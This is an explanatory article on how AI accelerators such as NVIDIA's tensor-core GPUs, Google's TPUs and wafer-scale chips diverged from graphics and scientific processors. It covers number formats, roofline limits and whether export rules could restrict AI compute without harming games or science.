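# How AI accelerators have diverged from graphics and scientific processors, and whether AI compute can be restricted separately

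## Graphics, simulation and neural networks on one processor

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that carries out the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw three-dimensional scenes for computer games. In the 2000s scientists found ways to simulate fluids, weather and molecules on the same chips, and from about 2012 AI researchers trained neural networks on them. For some years one line of products served all three groups. AI accelerators are processors designed mainly to train and run neural networks, and since 2017 they have moved away from graphics and scientific simulation. Some are still GPUs, while others, such as Google's Tensor Processing Units, have no graphics hardware.

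How far AI accelerators have diverged from graphics and scientific processors matters for policy because the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to certain countries. If AI accelerators are now a different kind of machine, a rule or a technical limit could cover them without affecting games or science. If the processors still overlap, a restriction will either miss much AI computing or affect people who do none. Most of the evidence comes from one American company, NVIDIA, which has over 80 per cent of desktop GPU sales and over 90 per cent of data-centre GPU sales, according to figures cited in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026).

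### Three kinds of arithmetic

A game stores a scene as a mesh of triangles. For every frame, the GPU works out where each corner (vertex) falls on the screen by multiplying a vector by a four-by-four matrix and then dividing. It fills the triangles with pixels and runs a short program, called a shader, to find the colour of each pixel. A screen of 1,600 by 1,200 has 1.9 million pixels, and each one's colour can be calculated independently, so the GPU can run thousands of calculations at once. Shaders work mostly in 32-bit numbers. Other steps run on fixed-function circuits, each of which does a single job. *NVIDIA Tesla* (Lindholm, Nickolls and colleagues, 2008) describes these circuits in the GeForce 8800, a gaming chip from 2006, where they find the pixels that a triangle covers, fetch and smooth the images that give surfaces their texture, and decide which object hides which.

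*Mixed-precision numerics in scientific applications* (Kashi, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes nonlinear partial differential equations as the tool that unites most fields of scientific computing, from fluid flow to quantum physics. A typical simulation program lays a grid over space, stores quantities such as pressure and temperature at each point, and updates them step by step from nearby values. *Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson) analyses one routine that combines seven neighbouring points for each update, on a three-dimensional grid with 256 points a side, or about 17 million points. Other programs solve a huge system of equations in which almost every coefficient is zero (a sparse system). Scientists usually use 64-bit numbers for this work because, according to Kashi and colleagues, they make it relatively easy to get robust and accurate answers.

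A neural network passes data through layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by a large matrix of learned weights. Processing many inputs together means multiplying one large matrix by another. Neural networks also tolerate errors, which NVIDIA's *Inside Pascal* (2016) attributes to backpropagation, the training procedure that repeatedly measures the error in the output and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Later adjustments can make up for a small rounding error in an earlier one. A simulation that steps forward in time has no known right answer to correct itself against, and an error in one step becomes part of the input to the next.

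### What 64 bits buy

Computers hold most fractional numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation:

value = ± 1.f × 2^e

A floating-point number has one bit for the sign, a group of bits for the exponent e, and the rest for the significand f. The exponent bits determine how large or small the number can be, and the significand bits determine how closely neighbouring numbers are spaced. The FP64, FP32 and FP16 formats use 64, 32 and 16 bits, and FP64 is also called double precision.

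| Format | Exponent bits | Significand bits | Largest value, roughly | Gap between 1 and the next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 11 | 52 | 10^308 | 2.2 × 10^−16 |
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^−7 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.00098 |

FP64 keeps about 16 decimal digits, FP32 about 7 and FP16 about 3. With fewer digits, a long sum of shrinking terms stops growing sooner. In *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic?*, the numerical analyst Nicholas Higham added up the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which grows without limit in exact arithmetic. In FP16 the total stops at 7.0859 after 513 terms, because FP16 numbers between 4 and 8 lie 1/256 apart and the computer rounds away any term smaller than half that gap. The total is also wrong by then, since the exact sum of those 513 terms is about 6.82. In FP32 the total stops at 15.404 after 2,097,152 terms, and in FP64 it stops at 34.122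 after some 280 trillion. A climate model that adds a tiny change to a large stored value at every time step can fail in the same way.

### Area and power as a budget

Higher-precision arithmetic takes more chip area. To multiply two numbers, a circuit has to combine every significand bit of one with every significand bit of the other. Counting the leading 1, that makes 53 × 53 = 2,809 combinations in FP64 and 11 × 11 = 121 in FP16. Real multipliers use shortcuts, and a processor contains much more than multipliers, but the rough proportion explains why a designer can fit many low-precision units into the space of one high-precision unit.

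Chipmakers print circuits through a mask of limited size, which limits the area of a single piece of silicon (a die), and large GPUs come close to that limit. Packaging several dies together provides more area, but each die adds cost, and the whole package has to stay within the power that a server can supply and cool. Every FP64 unit, texture circuit or block of on-chip memory therefore leaves less room for other components.

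Two of NVIDIA's data-centre cards from before 2016, the K40 and the M40, show the trade-off between double-precision (FP64) and single-precision (FP32) performance. Both used the same 28-nanometre manufacturing process, with dies of 551 and 601 square millimetres and power ratings of 235 and 250 watts. The K40 had 960 FP64 units, while the M40 had only 96. Peak FP64 speed fell from 1,680 billion to 213 billion operations per second, while peak FP32 speed rose from 5,040 billion to 6,844 billion. Most of the FP32 gain came from a faster clock, so the comparison does not show exactly how many FP32 units can replace an FP64 unit. It does show that NVIDIA could remove nearly all of a GPU's double-precision capacity and still sell a faster product to customers who did not need that capacity.

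### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

Arithmetic units can only work on numbers that have reached them, and memory delivers numbers at a limited rate, its bandwidth. How much this matters depends on a program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it fetches from memory. In 2008 Williams and colleagues, who prefer the term operational intensity, put the relation into one line:

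attainable speed = min(peak operations per second, bandwidth × intensity)

On a graph of speed against intensity, this forms a slope that rises to a flat top, which gives the roofline its name. Programs under the slope are limited by memory, while those under the flat part keep the arithmetic units busy. The slope meets the flat part at the ridge point, the lowest intensity at which a program can reach the chip's full speed.

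Take the P100, the data-centre GPU that NVIDIA brought out in 2016. In its faster version it had a peak of 5,304 billion FP64 operations per second and a bandwidth of 732 billion bytes per second, which puts the ridge point at 5,304 ÷ 732, or about 7.2 operations per byte. Williams and colleagues give intensities of at most 0.25 for multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector, 0.5 for the seven-point grid update and 1.64 for a three-dimensional Fourier transform. At those values the formula allows the P100:

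- 183 billion operations per second on the sparse matrix, about 3 per cent of its peak;
- 366 billion on the grid update, about 7 per cent;
- 1,200 billion on the Fourier transform, about 23 per cent.

Dense matrix multiplication is at the other end. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, but the chip has to move only 3n² numbers, which are the two inputs and the result. In FP64 that is 24n² bytes, so the intensity can reach n/12 operations per byte if the chip's caches (small, fast memories next to the arithmetic units) hold each number until the chip has finished using it. With n = 1,200 the intensity is 100, far to the right of the ridge.

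Extra arithmetic units therefore speed up neural networks a great deal but do almost nothing for a sparse solver. Williams and colleagues showed the effect on two AMD processors with the same memory system. The newer one had slightly more than four times the peak speed, which raised the ridge point from 1.0 to 4.4 operations per byte. A program with an intensity below 1 ran no faster on it.

*Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)* (Dally, Keckler and Kirk, 2021), written by two people at NVIDIA and its former chief scientist, estimates that a typical scientific program needs one to four bytes from memory for every double-precision (FP64) operation. The P100 could supply about 0.14 bytes per operation at its peak FP64 rate. Much simulation therefore needs double precision for accuracy and bandwidth for speed, and leaves most of the peak arithmetic capacity idle. Linpack, the benchmark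 used to rank the world's supercomputers, is an exception because it reuses its data enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. Neural networks can also be limited by bandwidth. A network that handles one input at a time multiplies a matrix by a vector, and performs only about one FP16 operation per byte.

### From unified shaders to the P100

Early GPUs had separate processors for vertices and for pixels, and scientists had to express their calculations as drawing triangles. Dally and colleagues put a GeForce 6 card at 108 billion operations per second, against 8 billion for an ordinary processor of the time. But having two types of processor wasted capacity in games, because large triangles left the vertex processors idle and small ones left the pixel processors idle. In the GeForce 8800 of 2006, NVIDIA replaced both types with 128 identical cores that could run both vertex and pixel programs.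 Lindholm and colleagues write that the generality this required "opened the door" to parallel computing of any sort. NVIDIA released CUDA, a programming system that let scientists write for the cores in a version of C.

That chip had no FP64 hardware, but the next generation, in 2008, had a little. *GeForce GTX 200 GPU Architectural Overview* (NVIDIA, 2008) reports that the GeForce GTX 280 combined 240 ordinary cores with 30 double-precision units, and reached 933 billion operations per second in FP32 and 78 billion in FP64. *NVIDIA GTX200* (Tynefield, 2008) gives the die size as 24.3 by 24.0 millimetres. Everyone who bought this gaming card paid for the 30 double-precision units, whether or not a game ever used them.

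In response to demand from scientists, the Fermi generation of 2010 raised FP64 performance to about 750 billion operations per second and added error-correcting memory, which matters when a calculation runs for weeks. By 2012, the design was succeeding in both scientific computing and neural networks. That year Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 18,688 NVIDIA GPUs, became the fastest in the world. AlexNet, a neural network trained for two weeks on two GeForce 580 gaming cards, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by such a wide margin that the field largely abandoned its older methods.

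The P100 followed in 2016, with a peak of about 5 trillion operations per second in FP64, 10 trillion in FP32 and 21 trillion in FP16. Each halving of the format doubled the speed, so no format had a special advantage. The FP16 speed needed little new hardware, because each FP32 core could work on two FP16 numbers at once. In its slides for the Hot Chips conference, NVIDIA gave "Deep Learning" as the reason for this feature. The same slides compare the P100 with the M40, which has 96 FP64 units, on AlexNet, and with the K80 on simulation programs. This choice of cards shows that NVIDIA had already begun to sell different chips for neural networks and simulation. The P100 was again a single chip for both.

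The P100 still had 224 texture units for graphics, but it used high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacks of memory chips beside the processor, while gaming cards kept the cheaper GDDR memory. By 2016, games and data centres shared an architecture and a programming system more than they shared chips.

One design could serve graphics, simulation and neural networks because the three workloads have a lot in common. According to Lindholm and colleagues, they all involve thousands of independent calculations and heavy floating-point arithmetic, need high bandwidth, and can tolerate delays in individual results as long as total throughput is high. They also credit the demands of the games market for a doubling of GPU performance every 12 to 18 months, and by early 2008 NVIDIA had shipped more than 50 million systems of the new type. Science and AI could share the economic benefits of that volume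 as long as the hardware added for them took up only a small part of the chip. From 2017 it took up more, beginning with the tensor core, NVIDIA's unit for multiplying small matrices in one instruction.

### Three tests of separability

AI computing is separable from another use of chips, in the sense that matters for a restriction, if three things hold:

1. Regulators and manufacturers can tell AI chips from the rest by properties they can check.
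2. The chips that stay free are too weak for large-scale AI, including when a buyer links many of them.
3. The other use can do without the restricted chips.

A rule that fails the second test does not hold AI back, while one that fails the third may do so but also harm gamers or scientists. The results may differ depending on whether the rule has to separate AI from graphics or from simulation.

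In 2016, NVIDIA's P100 could be told from a gaming card by its memory, but that difference indicated little about what each could compute. Four years earlier, AlexNet had shown that two gaming cards were enough for the best AI research of the day. Dally and colleagues describe language models that train on clusters of many thousands of GPUs, so the second test now depends on the links between cards as well as the cards themselves. The third test looks easy if the rule covers only data-centre hardware, since games do not run on it. A rule against all matrix units would also cover gaming cards, because NVIDIA has put tensor cores in them since 2018, and games use these to sharpen images with a neural network.

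The P100 failed the first test for separating AI from simulation, because NVIDIA's data sheet marketed it as a single product for both. It did no better on the third test, because the leading supercomputers had come to depend on such chips, and all five of the fastest machines on the June 2025 ranking use GPUs. But Del Sozzo and colleagues find that double-precision (FP64) speed in NVIDIA's top data-centre GPUs peaked in 2022 and then fell, which makes an AI chip easier to recognise and less useful to a scientist. Judging by the roofline model, a scientist could instead use a chip with ample bandwidth, solid FP64 performance and little low-precision matrix arithmetic. Such a chip would be poor for training large networks, although its bandwidth would still be useful for running them.

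## Matrix units in GPUs and in dedicated AI chips

In 2017 NVIDIA added matrix units, which it calls tensor cores, to its data-centre GPU, and Google published the design of a chip built around one very large matrix unit. A matrix unit multiplies whole blocks of numbers in one instruction, whereas a GPU's general-purpose vector units process numbers element by element. Matrix units helped neural networks a great deal but did little for many simulation programs.

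### The first tensor core

The V100, which succeeded the P100 in 2017, has 640 tensor cores. In the design that NVIDIA's *The World’s Most Advanced Data Center GPU* describes, each tensor core takes three blocks of four by four numbers and calculates

D = A × B + C

A and B hold FP16 numbers, while C and D can be in FP16 or FP32. The number in row i and column j of the result is

d_ij = a_i1·b_1j + a_i2·b_2j + a_i3·b_3j + a_i4·b_4j + c_ij

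Multiplying two 4×4 matrices produces 16 numbers. Each number takes four multiply-accumulates, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running sum, so the whole calculation takes 64. A tensor core performs that many in every clock cycle. If each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, the 640 tensor cores on Nvidia's V100, running at 1.53 billion cycles per second, reach 640 × 64 × 2 × 1.53 billion, or about 125 trillion operations per second. The chip's vector units reach 15.7 trillion in FP32 and 7.8 trillion in FP64.

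Adding C lets the hardware build large products out of small ones. Software cuts two large matrices into blocks, multiplies the first pair of blocks, and feeds the result back in as C when it multiplies the next pair. NVIDIA's programming tools give programmers 16-by-16 blocks instead of four-by-four ones, and a group of 32 threads handles each block together. Multiplying two 16-by-16 blocks takes 4,096 multiply-accumulates, or 64 of the four-by-four operations.

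Keeping the running sum in FP32 limits the accuracy lost to short inputs. The product of two 11-bit FP16 significands has at most 22 bits, and FP32 has room for 24, so each product is exact and rounding errors arise only when the tensor core adds the products. An FP32 sum also keeps growing for far longer than an FP16 one, as Higham's series showed. The result is still less accurate than ordinary FP32 arithmetic because the inputs are in FP16. *SGEMM-cube* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also cites earlier findings that tensor cores may cut off surplus bits in the sum instead of rounding to the nearest value, which biases the total.

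In NVIDIA's own measurements, the V100 multiplied large matrices with FP16 inputs and FP32 sums more than nine times as fast as the P100 multiplied FP32 matrices. For programs that needed FP32 inputs, the V100 was at most 1.8 times as fast as the P100.

The V100 was still a full GPU, with 320 texture units and one FP64 unit for every two FP32 units, the same ratio as in the P100. NVIDIA described the area and power the tensor cores needed as "modest" without giving a figure. The die grew from 610 to 815 square millimetres, but NVIDIA also added more of the chip's other components, so the growth is weak evidence of the tensor cores' size.

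### One instruction for many operations

Besides doing arithmetic, a processor spends energy fetching each instruction, decoding it, and collecting the numbers the instruction needs. Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules per instruction on an old 45-nanometre manufacturing process in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023). The arithmetic in one FP16 multiply-add takes 1.5 picojoules, so about 95 per cent of the energy goes on overhead. A tensor-core instruction has the same overhead but does more arithmetic, which takes 110 picojoules, so overhead falls to about 21 per cent of the energy.

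The energy used by that instruction suggests that it performs all 64 multiply-adds of one four-by-four block. If so, it uses 140 picojoules to do what would take about 2,000 with 64 separate instructions. Newer manufacturing processes have changed these figures, but the saving remains because it comes from the design.

Matrix units also read fewer numbers. Sixty-four separate multiply-adds need three inputs each, or 192 reads, while the tensor core reads the 48 numbers in A, B and C once. As with whole matrices, reuse grows with size, and a block of n × n numbers needs 3/n reads per multiply-accumulate:

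- 0.75 for a block of 4 by 4;
- 0.19 for a block of 16 by 16;
- 0.02 for a block of 128 by 128.

Reading from memory uses a lot of energy compared with arithmetic. By Dally's figures, fetching a 32-bit number uses 5 picojoules from a small on-chip memory and 640 from external memory, while an FP16 multiplication uses 1.1. Larger blocks therefore save energy, as long as the program has matrices big enough to fill them.

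Dally also breaks down a thousandfold rise, over about ten years, in the peak speed at which NVIDIA's GPUs run trained networks (inference). He attributes a factor of about 16 to shorter number formats, 12.5 to complex instructions such as those of the tensor core, and only 2.5 to better manufacturing. The remaining factor of 2 comes from skipping zeros and applies only to suitable matrices. Simulation programs that need double precision and do not multiply matrices could benefit from the better manufacturing but from little of the rest.

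### Larger blocks in later GPUs

NVIDIA enlarged the blocks with each major redesign but did not always keep the old sizes. Sun, Stuijk and colleagues (2022) found that the Ampere generation of 2020 had dropped the V100's small matrix instruction. A program that still uses it runs on the ordinary arithmetic units, about ten times more slowly. Peak figures, in trillions of operations per second, show how much faster the matrix units became than the vector units. NVIDIA gives the figures for the V100, and Xue and colleagues list those for the later chips.

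| GPU | Year | FP16, matrix units | FP32, vector units | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 15.7 | 8 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 19.5 | 16 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 67 | 15 |

The ratio doubled once and then levelled off, because the H100 also gained many vector units. Matrix instructions in the 2024 Blackwell generation are two to four times as fast as those of the H100, according to NVIDIA's *Blackwell SM100 GEMMs*.

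In the A100, the tensor cores read their inputs from registers, the small and very fast stores that belong to individual threads, and write their results back there. Larger blocks take up more registers, leaving fewer for the threads' other work. MLC's *The Evolution of Tensor Core Data Layouts* describes how NVIDIA moved the data out of the registers in steps. The H100's tensor cores can read their inputs directly from a larger on-chip memory that many threads share, but the running sums stay in registers. Blackwell chips keep the sums in a separate memory for the tensor cores.

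In an example from MLC's *Blackwell Tensor Core*, one Blackwell instruction multiplies a 128×16 matrix by a 16×16 matrix. This takes 32,768 multiply-accumulates, 512 times as many as the V100's basic matrix operation. A single thread issues the instruction, whereas the V100 needed 32 threads acting together. The tensor core is now almost a separate machine inside the GPU, with its own memory and very few instructions.

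Matrix units can also support high precision. Del Sozzo and colleagues list double precision (FP64) among the formats that NVIDIA added to later tensor cores, along with much shorter ones. A dense double-precision multiplication can then save instructions and reads in the same way. Chip makers decide on commercial grounds how much of the chip to give to such a unit.

### One number's path through a systolic array

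Google turned to matrix units because it expected to run short of computing power. In 2013 its engineers estimated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would have to double its data centres to run the neural networks for speech recognition. They designed a chip for inference, the first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and had it running in data centres within 15 months. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the chip, which Google had used since 2015.

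The core of the chip is a grid of 256 by 256 cells, each of which can multiply two 8-bit integers and add the product to a sum. Engineers call the grid a systolic array, after the pumping of the heart, because data moves from cell to cell in a steady rhythm. A two-by-two grid shows how it works. The chip first loads the neural network's weights, and each cell keeps one: 2 and 4 in the top row, 1 and 6 in the bottom row. The inputs are 3 and 5.

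1. In the first clock cycle, the 3 enters the top-left cell. The cell multiplies it by 2 and passes the product, 6, to the cell below.
2. In the second cycle, the 3 moves right to the cell that holds 4, which passes 12 down. The 5 meanwhile enters the bottom-left cell, which multiplies it by 1 and adds the 6 from above. The total of 11 leaves the grid at the bottom.
3. In the third cycle, the 5 moves right to the cell that holds 6, which adds 30 to the 12 from above. The total of 42 leaves the grid.

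The outputs 11 and 42 are the product of the inputs and the weight matrix. The 5 starts one cycle after the 3 so that it meets the partial sum moving down, and in the full grid these delays make each calculation cross the cells in a diagonal wave. The chip would read the 3 from memory only once, but the 3 would pass through 256 cells of the full grid and contribute to 256 different outputs. No cell has to store an intermediate result in memory. At 700 million cycles per second, the 65,536 cells perform 92 trillion operations per second, counting a multiplication and an addition separately.

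Because its work is so regular, the chip needs little control circuitry. Jouppi and colleagues report that control circuits take up 2 per cent of the die, compared with 30 per cent for computation and 37 per cent for data buffers. The chip has no caches, no multithreading and none of the circuits that ordinary processors use to predict what a program will do next. It has about a dozen instructions, which a host computer sends to it.

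Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with one of the two dies on NVIDIA's K80 card, using six of Google's neural networks. The TPU was 13.2 times as fast by geometric mean and 15.3 times as fast by a mean weighted by each network's actual use. Results for individual networks ranged from no speedup to 60 times as fast. Servers with TPUs did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as servers with K80s.

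The K80 was a weak baseline in some respects. It had no fast 8-bit arithmetic, Google ran it without its faster clock mode, and one of the networks had to return results within 7 milliseconds, which limited the GPU to 37 per cent of its best throughput. These conditions were realistic for Google's services in 2015, but they do not apply to training or to the GPUs with tensor cores that arrived two years later.

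The TPU was often idle because its weight memory delivered only 34 billion bytes per second. At that rate, the grid needed about 1,350 multiply-accumulates per byte of weights to run at full speed, but four of the six networks required 200 or fewer. The TPU averaged 21 trillion operations per second, less than a quarter of its peak.

A grid larger than 256 by 256 would not have helped, according to Jouppi and colleagues' performance model. One network used 600 by 600 matrices. A 256 by 256 grid covers such a matrix in nine steps, which take 18 microseconds in total. A 512 by 512 grid needs only four steps, but each takes four times as long, for a total of 32 microseconds. It is slower because much of the larger grid works on padding. The saving from larger blocks is therefore limited by the sizes of the matrices that customers use. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* shows that later TPUs used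 128 by 128 grids until the sixth generation, which returned to 256 by 256.

### Dedicated AI chips in 2026

Google has since added support for training and floating-point arithmetic to the TPU, along with other units. Its documentation describes a core with matrix units, a vector unit for the steps between matrix multiplications, and a scalar unit for control. The matrix units multiply numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format with the range of FP32, and add the products in FP32. The design has no hardware for drawing triangles or filtering textures, and the matrix units don't use FP64 for their inputs or sums.

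In April 2026 Google announced two eighth-generation TPUs, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives peaks of 12.6 quadrillion operations per second for the 8t and 10.1 quadrillion for the 8i in FP4, a 4-bit format. The 8t includes SparseCores, which fetch scattered entries from the large tables that recommendation systems use. The 8i replaces these with a unit that combines results from different cores, which speeds up word-by-word text generation.

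Google said at Hot Chips 2026 that circuits a workload does not use still take up chip area and part of the power budget, according to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). AI chips have therefore begun to diverge from each other through specialisation, for the same reason that they diverged from graphics and scientific processors.

Vahdat (2026), Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, announced two more models on 9 November in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*. According to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, the 8tx is for confidential inference and small-scale training, and the 8i Max has twice the computing power of the 8i. In mid-November Google still listed all four models as "coming soon", and the newest TPU generally available to rent was the seventh-generation Ironwood.

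Other dedicated chips follow two broad designs, which Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues (2025) call "tensor" and "manycore" in *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends*. Tensor chips are built around large matrix units, as the TPU is, while manycore chips spread the work over many small processors. None of the four product lines below has graphics hardware.

Amazon's Trainium is a tensor chip. According to Amazon's developer documentation, each core combines a systolic array with vector, scalar and general-purpose units. The longest floating-point format the documentation lists for these cores is FP32. Amazon released the third generation, Trainium3, in December 2025.

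Groq, an American start-up, also built a tensor chip, and NVIDIA licensed its technology in December 2025. Groq's original processor multiplied matrices in 8-bit integers and FP16 and had no FP64 units. It also had no caches, and the compiler fixed the timing of every operation in advance. NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU continues this line of chips and keeps its working data in on-chip memory.

Huawei's Ascend 910A has an FP16 matrix unit that reaches 256 trillion operations per second. Xue and colleagues list no FP32 or FP64 peak for it. The matrix unit cannot take FP32 inputs, so they built a software method to recover roughly FP32 accuracy. The later 910B and 910C keep the same core design, according to Reuther and colleagues, but China's SMIC, rather than Taiwan's TSMC, makes them. In September 2025 Huawei announced a successor series, the Ascend 950, for 2026.

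Cerebras, another American company, makes each chip from almost a whole silicon wafer. Its third-generation chip has 900,000 small cores and an area of about 46,000 square millimetres, roughly 57 times that of the V100. Reuther and colleagues class it as manycore. The cores calculate in 16 and 32 bits and have no FP64 hardware. But each core runs its own program on data in its own memory, which makes the chip more flexible than a systolic array.

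Many dedicated AI chips lack FP64, but not all do. MN-Core 2, from the Japanese company Preferred Networks, supports FP16, FP32 and FP64, and Reuther and colleagues describe it as a training chip. A regulator who treated FP64 support as proof that a chip was for science would misclassify it. A lack of graphics hardware is a better sign that a chip is not for games, but it does not distinguish AI chips from simulation chips, because simulations do not use texture units either.

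### Which simulation kernels fit a matrix unit

A program's kernels are the inner loops where it spends most of its time. A kernel suits a matrix unit if it multiplies large matrices with few zeros, reuses each number many times, and is accurate enough at the unit's precision. Some scientific kernels meet the first two conditions. Many quantum chemistry calculations consist mainly of matrix multiplication, as does solving a large system of equations in which most coefficients are not zero, which is the task in the Linpack benchmark. NVIDIA also names signal processing and fluid dynamics as fields that use matrix multiplication.

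Programmers can rewrite other kernels as matrix multiplications, but this can require many more operations. A Fourier transform is a multiplication by a matrix without zeros, but the usual fast algorithm exploits patterns in that matrix to avoid most of the arithmetic. For 1,024 points, the fast algorithm takes about 51,000 operations, while splitting the transform into two rounds of multiplication by 32-by-32 matrices takes about 524,000. The matrix version is faster only if the matrix unit is more than ten times as fast as the vector units and memory can supply data quickly enough.

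Dense matrix units handle sparse matrices inefficiently. If only 1 per cent of the coefficients are nonzero and they are scattered, 99 of every 100 multiplications are useless. NVIDIA's tensor cores can skip zeros, but Del Sozzo and colleagues note that they require a fixed pattern, with at least two zeros in every group of four numbers. This can double the speed for a suitably prepared neural network but does little for a matrix that is 99 per cent zeros.

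Iterative solvers, which improve an approximate answer in repeated steps, multiply a matrix by one vector at a time. The first TPU took 256 clock cycles to load a new block of weights into its matrix unit, but a single vector used that block for only one cycle before the unit needed the next block.

Matrix units also don't speed up kernels limited by memory bandwidth, such as the seven-point grid update. The V100's memory delivers 900 billion bytes per second, which limits this kernel to 450 billion operations per second with or without tensor cores. A program needs about 139 operations per byte to fully use the V100's tensor cores, and about 1,900 to fully use the TPU 8t in FP4.

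Irregular programs are also hard to run efficiently on TPUs, because the compiler prepares each program for matrices of fixed dimensions. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Cloud TPU* warns that recompiling whenever the dimensions change is too slow. A simulation that refines its mesh around a shock wave, or tracks which atoms are near each other, keeps changing the size of its data. The compiler also pads matrices with zeros to fill the grid. On a 128-by-128 grid, a matrix of 130 by 130 is padded to 256 by 256, and only 26 per cent of the result is real data. Google advises against using TPUs for high-precision arithmetic, and for linear algebra with frequent branching or many element-by-element operations. Such work makes up a large part of scientific computing.

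### Simulations on TPUs and Cerebras chips

Researchers have nevertheless run scientific programs on these chips. In *Large-scale distributed linear algebra with tensor processing units*, Lewis, Beall and colleagues (2022) used 2,048 cores of the third TPU generation for dense matrix multiplication, the task that suits the chips best. They multiplied two matrices, each with 1,048,576 rows and columns, in about two minutes. That takes 2.3 × 10^18 operations, or roughly 19 quadrillion per second. They worked at FP32 accuracy, which software can achieve by combining several BF16 multiplications, and extended the approach to solving systems of equations. Chemists and physicists who need large dense matrices could therefore use a TPU if FP32 is accurate enough for them.

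The Ising model, a standard model of magnetism, is less obviously suited to matrix units. It is a grid of spins that point up or down, and each spin's chance of flipping depends on its neighbours. In *High Performance Monte Carlo Simulation of Ising Model on TPU Clusters*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) summed the values of each spin's neighbours by multiplying blocks of the grid by a matrix with ones just above and below the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In a 128 by 128 matrix, only 254 of the 16,384 entries are ones, so more than 98 per cent of the multiplications are by zero.

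A TPU core was still about 10 per cent faster than a V100, and BF16 gave correct results. The model tolerates low precision unusually well because its spins of +1 and −1 add up to small whole numbers, which BF16 can hold exactly. The result shows that a wasteful method can compete when the matrix unit is fast enough, but not that BF16 would be precise enough for pressure or temperature.

Fluid flow is a harder test of precision. *A TensorFlow Simulation Framework for Scientific Computing of Fluid Flows on Tensor Processing Units* (Wang, Ihme and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that solves the equations for flows well below the speed of sound on a regular grid in FP32. The regular grid gives the compiler the fixed dimensions it needs, and the program ran efficiently on up to 2,048 cores. Its simulations of decaying turbulence and of a turbulent jet agreed statistically with reference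 solutions. Statistical agreement is a weaker requirement than accuracy at every point, but for turbulence it is often what engineers want.

The Cerebras chip has produced more surprising results on the kind of problem that suits matrix units least. In *Fast Stencil-Code Computation on a Wafer-Scale Processor* (2020), Rocki, Van Essendelft and colleagues solved a sparse system of equations from a seven-point stencil on a grid of about 548 million points. The first-generation chip reached 860 trillion operations per second, about a third of its peak, whereas by the roofline formula the P100 can reach at most 7 per cent of its peak on the seven-point update. Each core holds its part of the grid in its own memory and exchanges values with its neighbours, so the solver does not wait for external memory. But the solver used mostly 16-bit arithmetic, with 32-bit sums where errors would build up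 fastest, and many engineering problems need more accuracy.

Santos, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Molecular Dynamics Timescale Barrier Using a Wafer-Scale System*, simulated metals on Cerebras's second-generation chip, giving each atom its own core. With up to 800,000 atoms, the chip calculated more than 270,000 time steps per second, 179 times as many as Frontier, a supercomputer with tens of thousands of GPUs, managed on the same problem. Frontier cannot use most of its GPUs on such a small problem because they would spend their time exchanging data, but it can simulate far more atoms than the Cerebras chip has cores. The chip's advantage therefore applies to simulations of small samples over long periods, such as those that track the slow movement of boundaries between crystals, and to forces that act only between nearby atoms.

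For this kind of materials research, an AI accelerator without FP64 hardware was the best machine available, and a restriction on AI chips with no exception for science would take it away. Scientists who work with dense matrices or regular grids would lose the TPU as a useful option but could return to GPUs. Those with sparse, irregular or double-precision programs would lose little, since few of their programs could run well on a dedicated AI chip.

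## Number formats from 64 bits down to 4

Between 2016 and 2024, the shortest floating-point format on NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs shrank from 16 bits to 4. Shorter numbers take less energy to multiply and less memory to store, and they explain much of the rise in AI chips' peak speed. Neural networks tolerate the rounding errors if the training software takes some precautions. Graphics and simulation need more accuracy in most of their calculations, so they gain much less from shorter formats.

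### Why short numbers are cheap

The number of bit combinations in a multiplier grows with the square of the significand's length, and the multiplier's area grows roughly the same way, as the earlier comparison of FP64 with FP16 showed. The lengths below include the leading 1, which the formats do not store.

| Format | Significand length in bits | Bit combinations |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 53 | 2,809 |
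| FP32 | 24 | 576 |
| FP16 | 11 | 121 |
| BF16 | 8 | 64 |
| FP8 (E4M3 version) | 4 | 16 |
| FP4 | 2 | 4 |

By this estimate, about 700 FP4 multipliers fit into the space of one FP64 multiplier.

The estimate works well for multipliers alone. *BFloat16* (Wang and Kanwar, 2019) puts Google's BF16 multipliers at about half the size of FP16 ones and an eighth the size of FP32 ones, while the table implies 1/1.9 and 1/9. Dally gives areas of 7,700 square micrometres for an FP32 multiplier and 1,640 for an FP16 one on a 45-nanometre process, a ratio of 4.7, which is almost exactly the ratio of the squares.

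But a matrix unit also has to add up the products, and adders shrink less than multipliers as formats get shorter. To add two floating-point numbers, a circuit compares their exponents, shifts one significand into line with the other, and adjusts the result afterwards. According to *INT v.s. FP* (2025), these steps make floating-point adders need more hardware than integer ones. In Dally's figures, an FP32 adder takes up 4,184 square micrometres, 3.1 times as much as an FP16 adder at 1,360. AI chips also tend to keep the running sum in FP32 when the inputs are shorter. Switching from an FP32 multiplier to an FP16 one reduces the multiplier's area by almost four-fifths, but if the adder stays in FP32, the combined area falls only by about half, to 5,824 square micrometres.

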